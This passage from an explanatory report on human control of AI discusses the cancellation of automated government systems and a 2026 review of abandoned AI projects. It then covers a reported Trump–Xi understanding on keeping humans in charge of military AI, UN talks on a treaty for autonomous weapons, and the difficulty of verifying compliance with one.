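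These cases count against the idea that people can never take back what they hand to machines, but they do not show how often people do so. Redden and colleagues could not say how many systems remained in use, because governments kept no registers of them. The cancelled systems were also much simpler than the AI of 2026, and often failed at their job. It would be harder to cancel a system that worked well and had replaced the staff who knew how to do without it. A government agency also does not risk losing customers to a competitor while it changes back, as a company could.

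In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed the literature and collected real cases of organisations abandoning AI projects. They grouped the causes into six categories, one of which covers legal concerns such as liability and data protection. They found that organisations often stop for reasons other than ethics, such as cost or poor performance. Laws that change costs may therefore influence companies that would not respond to appeals to conscience.

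### Human control of weapons

Regulators have little influence over a great power's armed forces through control of market access, and the AI Act does not apply to military systems. Human control of weapons therefore depends on the rules states set for themselves and the agreements they make with each other.

The understanding between Trump and Xi in November 2026 is weak even as a promise. AsiaOne's report relies on a television interview with Bessent, who said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Under the second, narrower wording, a general could order an attack and then let drones choose the targets. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions.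 Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

Part of this promise may need no enforcement, because neither government wants a machine to start a war, whatever the other does, and a major operation usually leaves time for a president to approve it. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pressure to leave people out is much stronger for fast tactical decisions, as in missile defence or a battle between drone swarms.

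A binding treaty on autonomous weapons is still some way off. At UN talks in Geneva that ended on 21 November, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks work by consensus, so any one country can block a result. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the opponents, as countries did for landmines in 1997, but it would not bind several of the states that make the most advanced weapons.

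Inspectors would also struggle to enforce such a treaty. A drone that needs a person's permission to fire can look exactly like one that does not, and its owner could remove that requirement with a software update. Activists say armed drones have already struck targets on their own in a few conflicts, though armies have not yet widely deployed drones that do this.
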